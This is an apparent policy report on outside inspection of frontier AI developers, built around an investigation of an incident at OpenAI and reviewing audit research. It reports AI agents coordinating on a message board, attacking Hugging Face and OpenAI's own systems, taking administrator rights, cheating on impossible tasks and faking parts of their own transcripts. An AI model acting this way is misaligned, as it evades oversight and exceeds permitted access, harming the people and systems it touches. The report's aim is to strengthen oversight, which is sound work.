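Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They read, or had software read, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

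They could not query the model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access too. They also had to request data because they could not retrieve it themselves, and the outcome of those requests is probably the most useful finding for anyone designing an inspection power.

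For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one, but most of those agents were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the exercise and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had interacted with the board. This time the investigators sampled 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them, and matched another six to an agent in the set.

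The investigators learned only on this third visit that agents had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts. An agent could appear to run one command while running another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained such fakes. All the fakes the investigators noticed were small experiments.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the first set to mislead anyone, and METR calls the company very forthcoming. But OpenAI's search of its own files missed about 70% of the relevant material, and outsiders noticed because they had a second source to check against.

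#### What they could not establish

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover whether the company's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went, whether the planned fixes were adequate or how training had produced the behaviour. They also did not cover the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

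Some doubts remained even on the seven questions. METR considered tampering unlikely but could not rule it out, because agents had gained administrator rights over the machines running Artifactory by 19 July and OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They admit that they could not be sure its account of the other agents was truthful.

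OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of its scope and terms, and it limited quotations of raw reasoning to thirty. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite the investigation's narrow terms as evidence that the authority of outside auditors is still unsettled. They add that the break-in did not trigger California's reporting law, SB 53, which defines "critical safety incident" narrowly.

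#### Would less access have been enough?

Black-box access would have revealed very little. The main model was not available to the public, and GPT-5.6 Sol was available only with filters that METR thinks would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Testers might have noticed that the model cheats when a task is impossible, but they could hardly have discovered that hundreds of copies would organise themselves, because they would not have run that many together with a shared place to post messages.

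Officials could have learned much more from a document request, including which models took part, what instructions they had and when each step happened. They could also have asked about OpenAI's decision to approve a restart on 7 July, which the seven questions didn't cover. Agents had first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June. On 4 July their traffic crashed it, which led to a security investigation, and on 6 July OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, erasing the messages on the old one. Records of the restart decision would show who approved it and whether they knew that the agents had been talking to each other.

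But if officials had made a document request for "all transcripts relating to the attack", they might well have received the first 285, with a truthful letter saying that these were the results of a search. Officials also needed the board itself, the ability to sample from it, and staff who could explain how the search worked.

Access to the weights might have helped explain why the model behaved as it did, but inspectors could have learned whether it would do so again simply by querying it. For this incident, at least, they needed logs and people much more than white-box access.

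### What the research shows

In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They based this on what each technique makes possible, and did not settle how much each further step of access is worth.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* divides access into what evaluators can do with a model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have to test it. Access to a model's internals doesn't help evaluators who have no time to examine them. Testing time can be short. For example, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

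The paper proposes black-box access for minor updates and white-box access for models that make a sudden leap in ability. It also proposes an intermediate level, "grey-box" access, which includes some internal data, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. The scheme is reasonable, but somebody has to judge how big the leap is before anyone has tested the model properly.

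Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit by how far an outsider can rely on the result.

| Level | Time and access | Estimated cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; an API to several versions, filters on or off, a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2 | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, incident records, interviews | About $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
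| 3 | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous; checks on the hardware, visits at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of |

They call level 1 the peak of current practice and want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. They are offering expert judgments, and they describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

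Their most useful warning is that an audit can cover the wrong model. A company runs many models at once, and an auditor can correctly find that the famous one is under good control while the company runs a riskier one elsewhere. The models that attacked Hugging Face fit this description almost exactly. An audit of OpenAI's public products could have been fully accurate and still missed the model that did most of the damage.

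#### An experiment on access

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure the value of access by setting automated auditors three tasks and varying how much of the model's internals they could see, how many queries they could make, and how much computing power they had.

In the first case, the auditor had to estimate how differently a simple model treated two groups of people. More queries and computing power helped a lot. Seeing inside the model hardly helped, which makes sense because unequal treatment shows up in a model's outputs.

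The second task was to catch a cheating developer, who answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different query. Auditors that saw only the model's final decisions did no better than guessing, no matter how many queries they made. They improved steadily as they saw more of the internals, which are harder to fake.

In the third task, auditors tried to spot lies by four openly available language models. The researchers scored each auditor by how often it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 examples but no access to the models' internals, auditors scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 examples and access to one internal layer, they scored 0.92. With 3,000 examples and one layer, they scored 0.98, and access to more layers added almost nothing.

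That last result should suit developers, because a firm can let an auditor read one layer's calculations through an API without handing over any weights. But when the researchers tested the best-equipped auditors on kinds of lies absent from their training, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds more access made the score worse. This matters because an inspector won't know in advance how a frontier model might lie. The models tested were also much smaller than today's best, and the first two tasks used tiny ones.

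Other evidence favours deeper access more clearly. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data found it, but the team limited to an API did not.

### The case for less

Developers can make a good argument that officials should start with documents and an API, and ask for more only when they can say what is missing. Most of an overseer's questions are about records, and the investigators of the worst known incident learned a lot without access to weights. The experiments found that a little access to a model's internals can be nearly as useful as a lot, and that extra queries can sometimes substitute for it. Each further level of access takes staff time and adds some risk of a leak.

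This is right as a rule about the sequence of steps, and the Commission would probably have to justify an order for model weights that way anyway. But it fails as a permanent limit, for two reasons.

First, less access works best when the firm is honest and competent. In the experiment's second task, an overseer with only an outside view did badly against a developer that cheated, and the 285 transcripts show that even a cooperative developer can send the wrong material. An overseer who can never get more access cannot tell these cases apart.

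Oversight also needs more than API access because models may behave well when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to support about a model that might work against it: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would notice if the model reasoned about it. Only the second claim depends mainly on testing the finished model. The others depend on training records, internal logs and access to the model's reasoning, none of which a customer's API provides.

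Officials should start with the least access that could answer their question. They should be able to get more access when the first answer is incomplete or depends on trusting the firm, and they should have to state which reason applies.

### Government testers or private ones

The European Commission's difficulty is staffing. According to Pisonero Hernández, about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety earlier in 2026, most of them with technical backgrounds. Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 people.

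A right to see logs is of little use to an agency that lacks the staff and computing power to analyse them. In the Hugging Face investigation, three experts took six days to study about a week of events, with AI doing most of the reading. If the AI Office put six people on each evaluation, a unit of 36 could run six at once, but it would have no one left to read the answers to its information requests. The unit would also need computing power. During the investigation, OpenAI raised the team's processing limit from 40 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute to 400 million, which METR says was very helpful.

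Private evaluators have more of the necessary skills, but they mostly work at developers' invitation. Developers decide who gets access and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) observes, and researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats.

Officials should decide the questions, demand the records and interview staff, and they should appoint private experts to do most of the technical testing. The EU's rules already allow much of this. Licensed verifiers of the kind American bills propose could also work if the agency, rather than the developer, chose them or at least had the power to replace them.

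### Visits or residents

An evaluator who works inside a company for months learns what is normal there. At OpenAI, the visitors needed three trips to find out which data to ask for, which a resident evaluator would probably have known on the first day. Resident evaluators can also see models during training, when much of what Apollo wants to check happens.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September. OpenAI signed up four groups of assessors in November, but Mowshowitz thinks the terms fall well short of the pledge. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such schemes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if nobody acts on their findings.

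Resident inspectors can come to share the company's outlook, as bank examiners sometimes have, though rotating them helps. Placing three at each of about six frontier developers would take up half the AI Office's evaluation unit, which is a lot but possible. Visiting specialists could handle questions that need unusual expertise, such as in biology or chip security.

### After an incident or before release

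In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before public release. Examination at that stage is easy to explain to voters, and it gives the overseer leverage while the company is still keen to launch.

Inspection triggered by a model's release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the main model was never going to be released and the agents did their damage during a test. A better trigger would be when a company first lets a powerful model run with tools and other agents, whether in training, testing or everyday work. Apollo Research similarly argues that a misaligned model deployed internally could interfere with its successor long before any customer sees either.

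Another weakness of waiting for incidents is that evidence disappears. The investigators reached their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, 16 days after the end of the period they were to study. By then the company had replaced the first message board and deactivated the main model, both for good security reasons. An overseer needs rules that require developers to preserve copies of the logs before they clean up, and to report incidents that occur in testing. Without those reports, it may never learn that there is anything to preserve.

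If officials could have only one of these, they should choose early access over testing at release, because release is the only stage when outsiders will see the model anyway.

### Capture, cost and political misuse

Critics doubt that the evaluators are independent. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points to money from the effective altruism movement, whose donors have long funded work on catastrophic AI risk, and to people who move between evaluators, funders and AI companies. One METR board member, for instance, used to advise Transluce. If the critics are right, a developer that hires several evaluators may not be getting several independent opinions.

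Bak-Coleman's examples show that these ties exist, but not that any finding was wrong. Donors who fear AI might encourage evaluators to find danger, while hopes of a job at a developer might encourage them to overlook it. The practical remedy is to recruit evaluators from outside this small community as well, for example from computer security firms and accountancy.

METR, an evaluator, provides the more telling evidence of capture. It says in a footnote that it depends on good working relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in, and that this "impacted judgment calls" in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Any group in its position would feel the same pressure. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators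 publish.

An inspection power deals with this problem directly, because an expert appointed by the government doesn't need the company to invite her back, though she may want the government to reappoint her. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate body to check auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, and want someone other than the developer to pay for audits at the higher levels. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to let evaluators say publicly where they disagree with each other, which would make a captured evaluator easier to spot.

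Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. If a level 3 audit cost $5 million a year, a company that spends $10 billion on AI over three years, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a "very large" developer, would spend 0.15% of that amount on audits. A start-up could not afford the same audit, which is a good reason to limit the deepest inspections to the biggest firms. People who can do the work are scarcer than money, and more funding would only partly fix that shortage.

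The concern about political misuse is harder to answer. In Fortune, Nolan (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who expects the Trump administration's "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" to be more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Representative Lori Trahan wants more oversight than Thierer does, but she also objects to secrecy, arguing in the same article that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

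An agency with broad access that did not have to say what it was investigating could search a critic's files until it found something embarrassing. The best protection is to require officials to state in every order what question they are trying to answer and why they need the access to answer it. A firm could then argue to a judge, for example, that checking a model's defences against theft does not require the chief executive's messages about an election. The firm would not have to prove the officials' motive.
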